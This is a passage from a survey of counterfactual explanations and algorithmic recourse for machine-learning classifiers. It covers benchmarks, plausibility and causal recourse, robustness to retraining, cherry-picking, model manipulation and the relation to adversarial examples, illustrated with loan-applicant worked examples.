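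In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) reimplemented AReS, a program that finds combinations of feature values that occur often in the data and assembles them into candidate rules. It then selects a small set of rules, at most 20 in their tests, that works for many people and recommends changes that are easy to make. To reach high success rates, it has to consider a very large number of candidates. It must also divide numerical features into ranges. Too few ranges make the recommended changes unrealistic, and too many make the search very slow. On one set of home-loan applications, AReS needed more than 18 hours to match what Ley and colleagues' improved version achieved in 5 minutes. The improved version is faster mainly because it discards weak and redundant candidates early.

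Even a good rule that prescribes the same change for everyone may fail for many members of a group. Cutting debt by 6 is enough for the applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 8, but someone with an income of 20 and a debt of 10 would have to cut it by 10. The newer methods GLOBE-CE and GLANCE choose a shared direction, such as "reduce debt", and let the amount vary. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, found that both succeeded for nearly everyone in their tests, while AReS succeeded for 17% of people in a dataset about income.

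### Measuring and comparing the methods

In the *CEL* benchmark, Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had often tested their methods on different data and models. The table gives the usual measures and shows which of seven methods for explaining individual classifications did best.

| Measure | Definition | Best results |
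|---|---|---|
| Validity | share of the returned instances that get the requested decision | CCHVAE and PPCEF, both nearly perfect |
| Proximity | distance between the original and the changed instance | CADEX |
| Sparsity | share of features that change | DiCE |
| Run time | time needed to produce the explanations | CCHVAE, 11.7 seconds on average |

A *low* sparsity score is good because it means few features changed. CADEX adapts techniques for fooling classifiers with small changes, a problem that Wachter and colleagues had recognized as almost the same as finding counterfactuals. CCHVAE and PPCEF use a learned model of the data to keep their counterfactuals realistic, and they usually change more features than DiCE. The slowest method, CEGP, took 474 seconds on average. No method was best on every measure, so the choice depends on whether users care more about small changes, few changes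 or realistic ones.

Reading the measures separately can also be misleading. In a test on breast cancer data, *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a slightly better proximity score for DiCE than for the paper's own method (0.917 against 0.900, where higher is better). But only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the diagnosis, compared with all of those from the paper's method. Many of the DiCE counterfactuals that failed to change the diagnosis were close to the original input because they had changed almost nothing in it.

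*FlowCF* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging distances over successful counterfactuals only. That creates a different bias, since a method that succeeds only for people near the boundary will have a short average distance. A fairer comparison would use only the people for whom every method succeeds and report the success rates separately.

Definitions of sparsity also vary between papers. *FlowCF* reports the share of features changed, separately for numerical and categorical features, whereas *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features. An explanation that changes 2 of 10 features may therefore have a sparsity of 2 in one paper and 0.2 in another.

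The published results in *CEL* are averaged over logistic regression and small neural networks, both of which have useful gradients. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the methods would rank on tree ensembles, where CADEX and the original version of DiCE would have no gradient to follow.

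## Making the suggested changes plausible, achievable and causally sound

The nearest input that gets a different decision may not help the person who wants one. It may describe an impossible person, like the law student with a grade-point average of 8.4 in Wachter and colleagues' first test. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a negative number of late payments would have got him the loan. Other counterfactuals require something that nobody can do, such as becoming younger. Still others ignore how one change affects another, so the person does more than necessary, or makes every suggested change and is rejected again.

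Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual instance resembles real inputs, and actionability is whether the person could bring about the suggested changes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example where the two differ. The data may well contain someone who resembles a rejected applicant but has a better credit score, so a better score is plausible. But the applicant can change her score only indirectly, such as by saving more, and predicting the result takes some causal knowledge.

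### Keeping close to real cases

The simplest remedy is to keep each feature within the range found in the data. This rules out impossible values but not strange combinations. For example, an income of $24,000 and a debt of $2,000 may each be common, even if nobody with that income owes so little. A density constraint can rule out such combinations. The program estimates from the data how common inputs like x′ are, and accepts x′ only if this density, p(x′), is above a threshold. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, also argue for avoiding rare inputs because classifiers tend to be less reliable on them, which means an applicant advised to match one may get the loan and then default.

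Some methods use a prototype, a typical member of the desired class, such as the average of several approved applicants. They add the distance between x′ and the prototype to the quantity the search minimizes, which pulls x′ toward ordinary approved cases. This can fail if the approved applicants form separate groups, because their average may fall between the groups, where there are no applicants.

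A generative model learns to produce realistic inputs from a few hidden numbers, called latent factors. Changing one factor can change several features at once, in combinations like those in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train a generator g by maximizing:

*C(α, Y) + λ D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))*

Here α stands for the latent factors that should affect the decision Y, and β for the rest. C measures how strongly α influences Y, and D measures how closely the generated inputs resemble the real ones. If λ is too small, the generated inputs become unrealistic, and if it is too large, the influence on the decision has little weight. The method needs the classifier's probabilities and gradients. The factors have no names, so someone has to look at generated examples to work out what each one means.

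These methods check where the applicant would end up but not how she would get there. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who learns that he should double his salary. People with that salary exist, but he may have to acquire new skills before he can become one of them. Their algorithm, FACE, therefore looks for a path through real cases:

1. Treat every person in the data as a point. Link two points if they are close together and the user's conditions allow the change. For example, the conditions can forbid any link to a lower age.
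2. Give each link a cost, such as its length multiplied by −log p, where p is the density halfway along it. If densities run from 0 to 1, a link through a region with density 0.05 costs about four times as much as an equally long link through a region with density 0.5.
3. List the people who get the desired decision, leaving out those in sparse regions and those about whom the classifier is unsure.
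4. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to anyone on the list.

The table applies this to the applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 8. Her bank subtracts twice the debt from the income and requires a score of 20.

| Person in the data | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the applicant | 24 | 8 | 8 | reject |
| P | 27 | 7.5 | 12 | reject |
| Q | 31 | 6.5 | 18 | reject |
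| R | 34 | 6 | 22 | approve |
| S | 24 | 2 | 20 | approve |

The nearest approved person, S, is 6 away, but if links can be at most 5 long, S has no links to anyone. The only path to approval goes through P and Q to R, so FACE recommends an income of 34 and a debt of 6. This recommendation is plausible, but R is 10.2 away, compared with 6 for S, and both features have to change instead of one. The recommendation also goes past the threshold, because FACE can recommend only points in the data.

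If the thresholds are too strict, FACE finds nothing, and the user has to relax them. FACE can also need a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports running it on only a sample of the data because a common implementation compares every pair of people. A deeper problem is that P, Q and R are different people observed at one moment, so their existence doesn't show that anyone has ever moved from P's situation to Q's.

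Links like these can also be used to test other methods. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas et al., 2024) checked how many counterfactuals from methods for whole groups had at least one feasible link to the data. On an income dataset, 85% of those from GLOBE-CE did when the test put no conditions on how features could change, but only 0.24% (one of 421) did with all the conditions applied. For AReS, the share fell from 52% to 16%. The paper's own method scored 100% both times, as expected of a method that uses these links, but it needed 21 counterfactuals with the conditions and 10 without them.

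Plausibility conflicts with closeness and sparsity. In the *CEL* benchmark, for example, the methods designed for realism usually changed more features than DiCE. Laugel and colleagues point out that many methods handle this conflict by prioritizing one goal. FACE restricts the search to dense regions before looking for the shortest path, while Growing Spheres prioritizes closeness over sparsity.

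### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, study recourse, the ability of a person to obtain a better decision by acting. They look for the cheapest action a that solves this problem:

*minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)*

A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x. A person can't change their age, can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and must have a whole number of credit cards. The program lists the permitted values of each feature, and a solver chooses one value for each. In a linear classifier, every permitted value adds a fixed amount to the score, so the solver can find, in under a tenth of a second, the combination that changes the decision with the least effort.

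If no combination succeeds, the solver proves it. Suppose the loan applicant can raise her income by at most 5 and cut her debt by at most 3. She can gain at most 11 of the 12 points she needs, so she has no recourse. An approximate search that finds nothing doesn't establish this, since it may have missed a solution. But the solver's conclusion depends on the limits. If she could actually cut her debt by 3.5, she would have recourse. If the limits are too loose, a bank could claim to offer recourse to someone who would have to raise her income from $50,000 to $1 million.

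Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population. If Q(x) is the share of people with a value of at most x, the cost of raising a feature from x to x + a is:

*log [(1 − Q(x)) / (1 − Q(x + a))]*

Under this cost function, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than six times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th. The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would make the cost of every increase negative. For audits, the cost is the largest percentile change in any one feature, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles.

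One audit covered 30,000 credit card customers and several models, each trained with a different penalty on the number of features used. The models were about equally accurate, but only those with many features gave everyone recourse. With few features, some people had no recourse, and the median cost of recourse for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The people without recourse had once defaulted on a loan, and the feature recording this could never change. Replacing "has ever defaulted" with "has recently defaulted" would solve this. In another audit, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 or over. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the model trained on all ages and 0.66 under the other.

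The proof of impossibility works only for linear classifiers. For other models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation near the applicant. This may find useful actions but can't show that none exist. An action can also satisfy every constraint but still be bad advice. In the second audit, the list of actions for a 28-year-old under the model for all ages includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

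### From changing a value to acting in the world

Ustun and colleagues' formula adds the changes a to a person's features x and leaves the other features as they were. Karimi and colleagues argue that this works for editing entries on a form, but that changing one feature in real life can change others. Someone who gets a better-paid job, for example, may also save more, pay off debts or borrow more. They represent such effects with a structural causal model, in which each feature has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a background term for everything else about the person.

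Suppose that each extra $1,000 of income lowers an applicant's debt by $500, according to the equation *debt = 18 − income/2 + u*. The program predicts the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Find the applicant's background term. With an income of 24, the equation gives a debt of 6 + u, and she owes 8, so u = 2.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for income with the new value, 30.
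3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that depends on income, keeping u the same. Her debt becomes 18 − 15 + 2 = 5.

Her score is then 30 − 10 = 20, which is enough. Keeping u the same fits Veltman's view of which facts to hold fixed, and the equations supply the dependencies that his view requires.

| Effect of each extra $1,000 of income | Raise needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | income 36, debt 8, score 20 |
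| debt falls by $500 | 6 | income 30, debt 5, score 20 |
| debt rises by $500 | no raise is enough | score stays at 8 |

A method that ignores causes recommends a raise of 12 in all three cases. In the second case, this is twice what she needs. In the third, she could double her income and still not get the loan.

Karimi and colleagues therefore minimize the cost of the action, not the distance to the changed instance:

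*minimize cost(A; x), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))*

Here h is the classifier, F⁻¹ recovers the background terms from the features, and F_A recomputes the features after the action A. The option closest to her present situation may not require the smallest action. With the earlier scaling by MAD (10 for income, 3 for debt), an income of 30 and a debt of 5 is 1.6 away from her present situation, while an income of 36 with her present debt is only 1.2 away. But to reach the first option, she only has to raise her income by 6, a change of 0.6, because the change in debt follows from the raise.

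In a test on German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared advice that ignored causal relations with advice that included them, for 50 people whom a model had classified as risky. Advice that ignored causes required 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. It would have had one 32-year-old man wait six years. With causes included, he could wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period by two months. But the researchers chose the causal graph themselves and fitted its equations to the same data. The reduction in effort holds only if that causal model is right, and the study did not test this by having people follow the advice.

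A recommended action can set a feature to a fixed value or change it by a fixed amount. "Get your debt down to 5" sets the debt at 5 regardless of income, while "pay off an extra 3" lowers it by 3 on top of any effect of a raise. Karimi and colleagues allow both. They also distinguish features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only through other features, such as a credit score, and from those that never change, such as race.

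An earlier method, by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, kept the usual search for counterfactuals and added a penalty for values that don't fit the causal equations. Karimi and colleagues object that this also penalizes deliberate actions. For example, paying off a debt makes it lower than the equation predicts. The penalty therefore favors changes to features that have no causes in the model, such as age and birthplace, which people often can't change.

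An action can also lead to a better decision without improving the outcome the decision is meant to predict. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which may raise a credit score but doesn't make repayment more likely. They model how an action affects both the features and the true outcome. Paying off a debt affects both, whereas moving it into a relative's name affects only the features. The lender looks for a scoring rule that still predicts well after people have responded to it. Since people's responses depend on the rule, the algorithm retrains until the rule stops changing, which the researchers prove will happen if people respond weakly enough to incentives. In their tests on credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to manipulate features that do not affect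 repayment.

### Actions that may or may not work

Knowing which features affect which is seldom enough to predict exactly how an action would affect one person. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) therefore attaches a probability to each counterfactual. In one example, its program, LEWIS, estimates that a rejected applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if her loan had been for furniture.

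The sufficiency score of a change from x′ to x is the probability that the decision would have been positive with x, given that the person actually has x′ and was rejected. Suppose that among people similar to an applicant, a bank approves 30% of those who ask to repay over 12 months and 72% of those who ask for 24. Suppose also that the longer period causes the difference and never turns an approval into a rejection. Of 100 people who ask for 12 months, the bank rejects 70. If all 100 asked for 24 months, it would approve 72, including the 30 it already approves. The change would therefore help 42 of the 70 rejected people, so its sufficiency score is 60%, rather than the 72% it would be if the score also counted people who were already approved. The necessity score is the probability that an approved person would have been rejected without some feature.

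LEWIS recommends the lowest-cost action with a sufficiency score of at least α. With α = 0.9, the action would have to get 63 of the 70 rejected people approved, which would raise the approval rate to 93%. In a test on 1,000 synthetic cases, every recommendation met the 90% requirement at the lowest possible cost. The data had to be synthetic because the test required knowing what would have happened to each person under another action, which real data never contain.

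### Several actions in order

Sometimes one action makes another possible. Karimi and colleagues mention a patient who can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. Similarly, a lender might offer to refinance the loan applicant's debt, reducing it by 3, but only once her income reaches 27. If she gets a raise of 3, her debt falls by 1.5, and refinancing then reduces it to 3.5. Her score is then 27 − 7 = 20, and the raise is only half as large as the one she needed before. A list of changed features wouldn't show that the raise has to come first.

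The steps in a FACE path are ordered, but each is another person's situation rather than an action. Belle's counterfactual plans consist of actions. The program has rules for when each action is possible and what it changes, so it can check every step. Someone has to write these rules, which are causal assumptions just as Karimi and colleagues' equations are.

### When nobody knows the causal model

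The main objection to causal recourse is that the true causal model is rarely available. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but reply that methods without a causal model also make a causal assumption, namely that no feature affects any other. The reply is fair, since that assumption is usually false, but a guessed causal model isn't necessarily better. In the table of raises, someone who assumed that debt would fall by $500 for each extra $1,000 of income would recommend a raise of 6. If income actually had no effect on debt, that raise would leave the applicant with a score of 14.

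If people know which features affect which others but not by how much, a program can consider a range of possible equations for those effects. Karimi and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using Gaussian processes, which fit many possible curves to the data and show where they differ. The program accepts an action only if the average predicted score exceeds the threshold by a margin that grows the more the curves differ.

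Another reply is to report a range instead of a single number. The 60% in the repayment period example depends on the assumption that a longer period never hurts anyone. Without that assumption, the 72 people approved for 24 months could include all 70 of those rejected for 12, so the sufficiency score could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Galhotra and colleagues derive such bounds from past decisions and a causal diagram, without needing the equations. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) removes the need for a complete diagram. It turns the available causal knowledge into constraints on an optimization problem, which narrows the bounds while keeping them valid.

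The direction of an effect may also be unknown. People with higher incomes may owe less because they can pay off their debts, or because debt makes it harder to get a good job. Data on income and debt alone may fit both explanations equally well. A raise of 6 is enough only if income affects debt, while a raise of 12 or cutting debt by 6 works either way. In this example, ignoring causes happens to give the safe advice, because the side effects can only help.

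Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, search for such safe actions systematically. They start with all the causal graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical dependence, fit equations to each, and look for the least demanding action that works under every graph. In their mortgage example, the least demanding action under each of two graphs fails under the other, but a slightly more demanding one, which changes both savings and debt, works under both.

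Sometimes no action works under every graph, so Li and colleagues also tried requiring success under only a given share of the graphs. In a simulated loan study with eight graphs, where applicants couldn't change their savings directly, requiring success under all eight produced an action for 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success under half of them raised this to 202, and more applicants actually got approved.

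In another simulation, with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, the looser rule did worse. The strict rule produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251. The looser rule, which required success under 80% of the graphs, produced advice for 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 because the true graph was sometimes among the four under which an action could fail. All 436 actions had passed a second check against the fitted models, so outside a simulation nobody could have told in advance which 252 would fail.

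## Why counterfactuals for the same decision differ, expire or can be manipulated

A counterfactual explanation is robust if it still holds after small changes to the input, the model or the way someone follows its advice. Many explanations are not robust. Different programs give the same loan applicant different advice, one program may give similar applicants different advice, and advice that works today may fail once the bank retrains its model. A company can also exploit this instability to hide discrimination. More robust methods exist, but they usually recommend larger changes, and their guarantees cover only some of the ways a model can change.

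### Ten programs, one decision

The loan applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 8 may be told to cut her debt by 6, raise her income by 12 or do some of each, depending on the distance measure. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens studied how much such answers vary in practice. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and used ten counterfactual programs to explain 200 decisions by each model.

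On average, about 62% of the features appeared in at least one of the ten explanations for a decision, and over 99.6% were missing from at least one. A company that could choose among the programs could therefore nearly always avoid mentioning a feature such as sex. But both figures depend on the length of the explanations as well as on disagreement between the programs. When explanations are short, a feature is likely to be missing from at least one, and a single program that changes many features can raise the 62% figure by itself. Most of the variety came from the six programs that look for realistic counterfactuals, which tend to change more features. The type of classifier made almost no difference.

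For one person in an income dataset, one program left unchanged half of the features that another changed. By choosing among the ten programs, a company could have left any feature out of this person's explanation, or included any feature except capital losses. All the explanations were correct, since each described a change that would alter the decision.

### Similar applicants, different advice

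*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) describes two applicants with similar finances. One is told that a slightly higher income would change the decision, while the other is told that she would need a much higher income and several other changes. The paper calls this unfair because similar people should get similar treatment.

Advice can change abruptly between similar applicants. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least $30,000 or a debt of at most $2,000, and a program picks the counterfactual at the smallest absolute distance. It would advise an applicant with an income of $24,000 and a debt of $7,900 to cut the debt by $5,900. If the same applicant owed just $200 more, it would instead advise raising the income by $6,000.

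The two recommendations are almost equally large, however, which follows from the triangle inequality. If x and z are two rejected applicants and x* is the nearest approved instance to x, then z could also move to x*, a distance of at most d(z, x) + d(x, x*). The same argument works with x and z swapped, so the smallest changes they need differ in size by no more than the distance between them. If one of two very similar applicants gets much harder advice, either the program has missed a nearer counterfactual, the distance doesn't reflect real effort, or the two have different options.

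Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues added random noise to each input and measured how far its nearest counterfactual moved. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the median distance was about 24 for two of the three types of classifier and slightly less for the third. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, which moves the input itself by about 24 on average, so the counterfactuals moved roughly as far as the inputs did.

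Their theoretical result has the same limitation. For a linear classifier with n features, the expected squared Euclidean distance between the two counterfactuals is n − 1. The researchers call this a "curse of dimensionality" because the distance grows with the number of features. But the expected squared distance between the two inputs is n. Moving both inputs to the boundary removes their difference in one direction and keeps the rest, so the counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the inputs.

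Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible made the advice more stable. It reduced how much the advice moved by 74% to 83% on wine data, but by only 4% to 14% on breast cancer and handwritten digit data. The requirement pulls counterfactuals toward the same typical cases, which makes advice more uniform but can also make it more demanding for people who were already close to approval.

### When the bank retrains its model

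Following advice takes time, and the model may change before the person applies again. Suppose the loan applicant cuts her debt by 6, which gives her a score of exactly 20. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained its model and now requires 21, so she is rejected again even though she did what the bank told her. If she had cut her debt by 7, her score would be 22 and she would get the loan.

The usual search stops just past the decision boundary, so even a small shift of the boundary can undo its advice. A robust search instead solves this problem, which Artelt and colleagues include in their survey of hardness results:

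*minimize d(x, x′), subject to h′(x′) = approve for every h′ in H*

H is the set of models that the bank might use next. For example, suppose the retrained model may subtract between 1.8 and 2.2 times the debt from the income and require a score between 19 and 21. In the worst case, it subtracts 2.2 times the debt and requires 21. To be protected against all these models, the applicant has to cut her debt by about 6.6 instead of 6, which is 11% more. A larger H would require a larger cut, and if H leaves out the model the bank adopts, the cut may not protect her.

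Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that researchers had tested each method for generating robust counterfactuals against model changes they chose themselves, so the published scores could not be compared. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and changed every network in eight ways, including retraining from new random starting weights, resampling the training data, mislabeling some of it, using a different architecture and slightly altering the weights. Each way produced 25 changed models, which the methods could not use when generating counterfactuals.

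The table shows the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Credit data: survived | Credit data: distance | Breast cancer data: survived | Breast cancer data: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
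| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

If the boundary is equally likely to move in either direction, about half of the counterfactuals just past it should remain valid. The first row is close to that.

The other methods differ in the changes they prepare for:

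- APΔS tests a candidate on 1,378 copies of the network with small random changes to the weights. If fewer than 99.5% of such copies would approve the candidate, the chance that all 1,378 do is at most about 0.995^1378, or one in a thousand.
- RNCE certifies that a counterfactual will survive *every* change to the weights within a small limit.
- BetaRCE trains a collection of plausible alternative models and estimates how likely the counterfactual is to remain valid among models of that kind.
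- RobX makes small random changes to the candidate, not to the model. It calculates the average predicted probability of approval minus the standard deviation, and if the result is too low, it moves the candidate toward a safer approved case from the training data.

On the credit data, most methods whose counterfactuals reliably survived retraining required about twice as much change as the method of Wachter and colleagues. But a larger change is not enough by itself to make a counterfactual survive. Returning the nearest approved person from the data required almost as much change as BetaRCE (0.86 against 0.92), but only 83% of those counterfactuals survived. The strict version of RobX required over 40% more change than the balanced version on the same data, with no visible gain.

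The guarantees are valid but cover only a narrow range of model changes. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights. Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for new starting weights and 4.9% for resampled data. Two networks can also make similar predictions with very different weights. When Kostrzewa and Zięba widened APΔS's limit enough to cover independently trained networks, it found no counterfactual for anyone in a small test. RNCE's counterfactuals remained valid after retraining, but its certificate does not guarantee this, and a different way of retraining could invalidate many of them.

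A high survival rate can also be misleading because it leaves out counterfactuals that were invalid from the start. On wine-quality data, 93% of the valid counterfactuals from ROAR-LIME, another robust method, survived. But only 73% of its counterfactuals had been valid for the original network, so just 68% of requests led to advice that worked both before and after the change. All the additional training data came from the same datasets, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the methods would work in a recession or under a new lending policy.

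Other recent methods account for uncertainty about the model when searching for counterfactuals. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains an ensemble of plausible models and looks for counterfactuals on which the models agree. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require the predicted probability of the desired class to be high and its variance to be low, and derive probabilistic guarantees from these conditions. Neither method was in the benchmark, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

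Advice can also fail when the person doesn't follow it exactly. If the loan applicant aims for a debt of 2 but only reaches 2.1, her score is 19.8 and the original bank rejects her. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that returns a region of valid counterfactuals. For this applicant, the region could be "an income of at least 23.5 and a debt of at most 1.5", which leaves some room for error in both features.

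### Choosing which explanation to disclose

When several valid explanations exist, a company can choose the one that makes it look best. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher on the measure that should have decided between them. In one of their examples, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It has five counterfactuals to choose from, including these two:

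| What would have changed the decision | Features changed | Scaled Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| being male and earning €3,000 more | 2 | 1.044 |
| having a permanent job, earning €1,000 more and being a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank has promised the explanation with the fewest changes, it should disclose the first one, which reveals that gender mattered. But it can look at the options before announcing that it uses Euclidean distance. The second explanation then ranks highest, and the stated procedure looks reasonable.

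Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a similar trick on income data. For each person, a company generated ten counterfactuals and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Checking ten people was enough to expose the company if it claimed to minimize Euclidean distance. If it claimed to minimize the number of changes, none of the first ten cases exposed it, and only 8 of the first 100 did.

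Random variation makes detection even harder. A simple version of DiCE copies values from other people in the data, starting with one feature and then trying more, and returns the first combination that changes the decision. Hinns and colleagues ran it with many random seeds, both with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. A ban can never improve the best possible explanation, yet in 25 of 100 comparisons the program changed fewer features on average with the ban than without it. An auditor who doesn't know the seeds therefore can't infer much from slightly worse explanations.

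Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules for standardized, reproducible explanations would help more than trying to detect cherry-picking afterward. If a bank has to fix its program, distance measure and random seeds before it sees any explanations, it can't tailor those choices to a particular case. Brughmans and colleagues similarly recommend that companies document these choices for review by a third party.

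### Training a model to favor a group

A company can also manipulate the model itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a company can train a model that appears to offer every group equally easy counterfactuals but offers a chosen group much easier ones after a slight alteration to the input. An auditor who compares the groups' unaltered applications would see nothing wrong. In experiments on loan and violent-crime data, the alteration made the recommended changes up to 20 times smaller for some groups.

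By the triangle inequality, a slight change to the input can only slightly change the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If such a change makes the recommended change 20 times smaller by the same measure of distance, the search must have missed much nearer counterfactuals for the original input. An auditor would therefore do better to compute the nearest counterfactual exactly when the model is small enough, or to repeat an approximate search from many points around each person.

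### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) mentions a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled as a rifle. Finding such an input is almost the same optimization problem as finding a counterfactual, since both involve searching for a nearby input that the model puts in another class.

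Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the formulas. For a model with a linear score, let w be the weights of the features and m the number of points by which the input falls short of the target. If Wachter and colleagues' method uses squared Euclidean distance, and λ now multiplies the distance instead of the error, the recommended change is:

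*m w / (λ + ‖w‖²)*

As λ approaches zero, this becomes m w / ‖w‖², which is also the change that DeepFool, a method for attacking classifiers, would make. (The paper says that the two agree at a particular λ above zero, but that value would not bring the score to the target.) For the loan applicant, w is (1, −2), m is 12 and ‖w‖² is 5, so both methods give her an income 2.4 higher and a debt 4.8 lower. She could follow this as advice by earning the money and repaying the debt, or use it to deceive the bank by only writing the new figures on the form.

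Searching for realistic inputs doesn't distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE, which finds counterfactuals with a generative model, has the same objective as a method for producing "natural" adversarial examples if both use the same generative model and no feature is protected from change.

Wachter and colleagues thought adversarial examples differed from useful counterfactuals because adversarial examples spread tiny changes over many features and describe unrealistic inputs. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, and that some altered images still fool classifiers after someone prints and photographs them. They think the difference is whether the changed features mean something to people, as a higher income does but a slightly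 brighter pixel does not.

Freiesleben objects that researchers also construct adversarial examples for loan applications, where every feature has a clear meaning. For instance, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. Other researchers distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by purpose, because an explanation is supposed to inform people about a change and an adversarial example to conceal one. But someone may ask for a counterfactual in order to deceive the bank, so purpose doesn't determine which of the two a changed input is.

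Freiesleben distinguishes the two by misclassification. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be, so a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He adds, as a less important difference, that a counterfactual must be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

The first criterion seems right but can be hard to apply. For example, whether approving a loan is correct depends on whether the applicant will repay, which nobody knows yet. The criterion also implies that a program can recommend an adversarial example without anyone intending it to. In the example from Avasarala and colleagues, opening dummy credit card accounts may get someone a loan without making repayment more likely. The second criterion is stricter than current practice, since most search programs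 can't guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual.

In 2019, Laugel and colleagues, who developed Growing Spheres, proposed a test for counterfactuals. A counterfactual passes if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the new class, and the model assigns that class everywhere along the path. The test doesn't require knowing the correct class of the changed input. Suppose that, because of a quirk in its training, the bank's model also approves anyone with an income between 23 and 25 and a debt between 7.4 and 7.5, although the data contain no such approved cases. The nearest counterfactual for the loan applicant is then to cut her debt by 0.5. Every path from there to a real approved applicant passes through inputs that the model rejects, so it fails. Cutting her debt by 6 takes her into the main approved region and passes. The test guards against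 such isolated errors, but a counterfactual that passes may still lie close to the boundary and stop working after retraining.

### What counterfactuals give away about the model

Counterfactual explanations also reveal information about the model, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that this can help recipients copy it or game it. Suppose the loan applicant knows that her bank uses a linear rule. If the bank tells her that she could cut her debt to 2 or raise her income to 36, it reveals its entire rule, because both points lie on the decision boundary and she can draw the line through them. Robust counterfactuals would reveal less, because they lie an unknown distance beyond the boundary. Giving people every available explanation would make cherry-picking harder, but Brughmans and colleagues note that it could also reveal more than necessary about a model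 that a company wants to keep secret.

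## Counterfactuals for images, text and language models

A program can change an applicant's income and leave the rest of the application alone, because income means something by itself. Pixels and words are harder to change one at a time. A single pixel's brightness usually has little to do with what a picture shows, and most random changes to pixels or words produce noise or broken sentences. Programs that explain image and text classifiers therefore often make changes with a generator, a model trained to produce realistic pictures or fluent text. Large language models can also suggest counterfactuals for their own answers. Researchers test these by giving the model the changed input and checking whether its answer changes. In the most exact test so far, models usually failed when they had to keep the change small.

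### From pixels to latent factors

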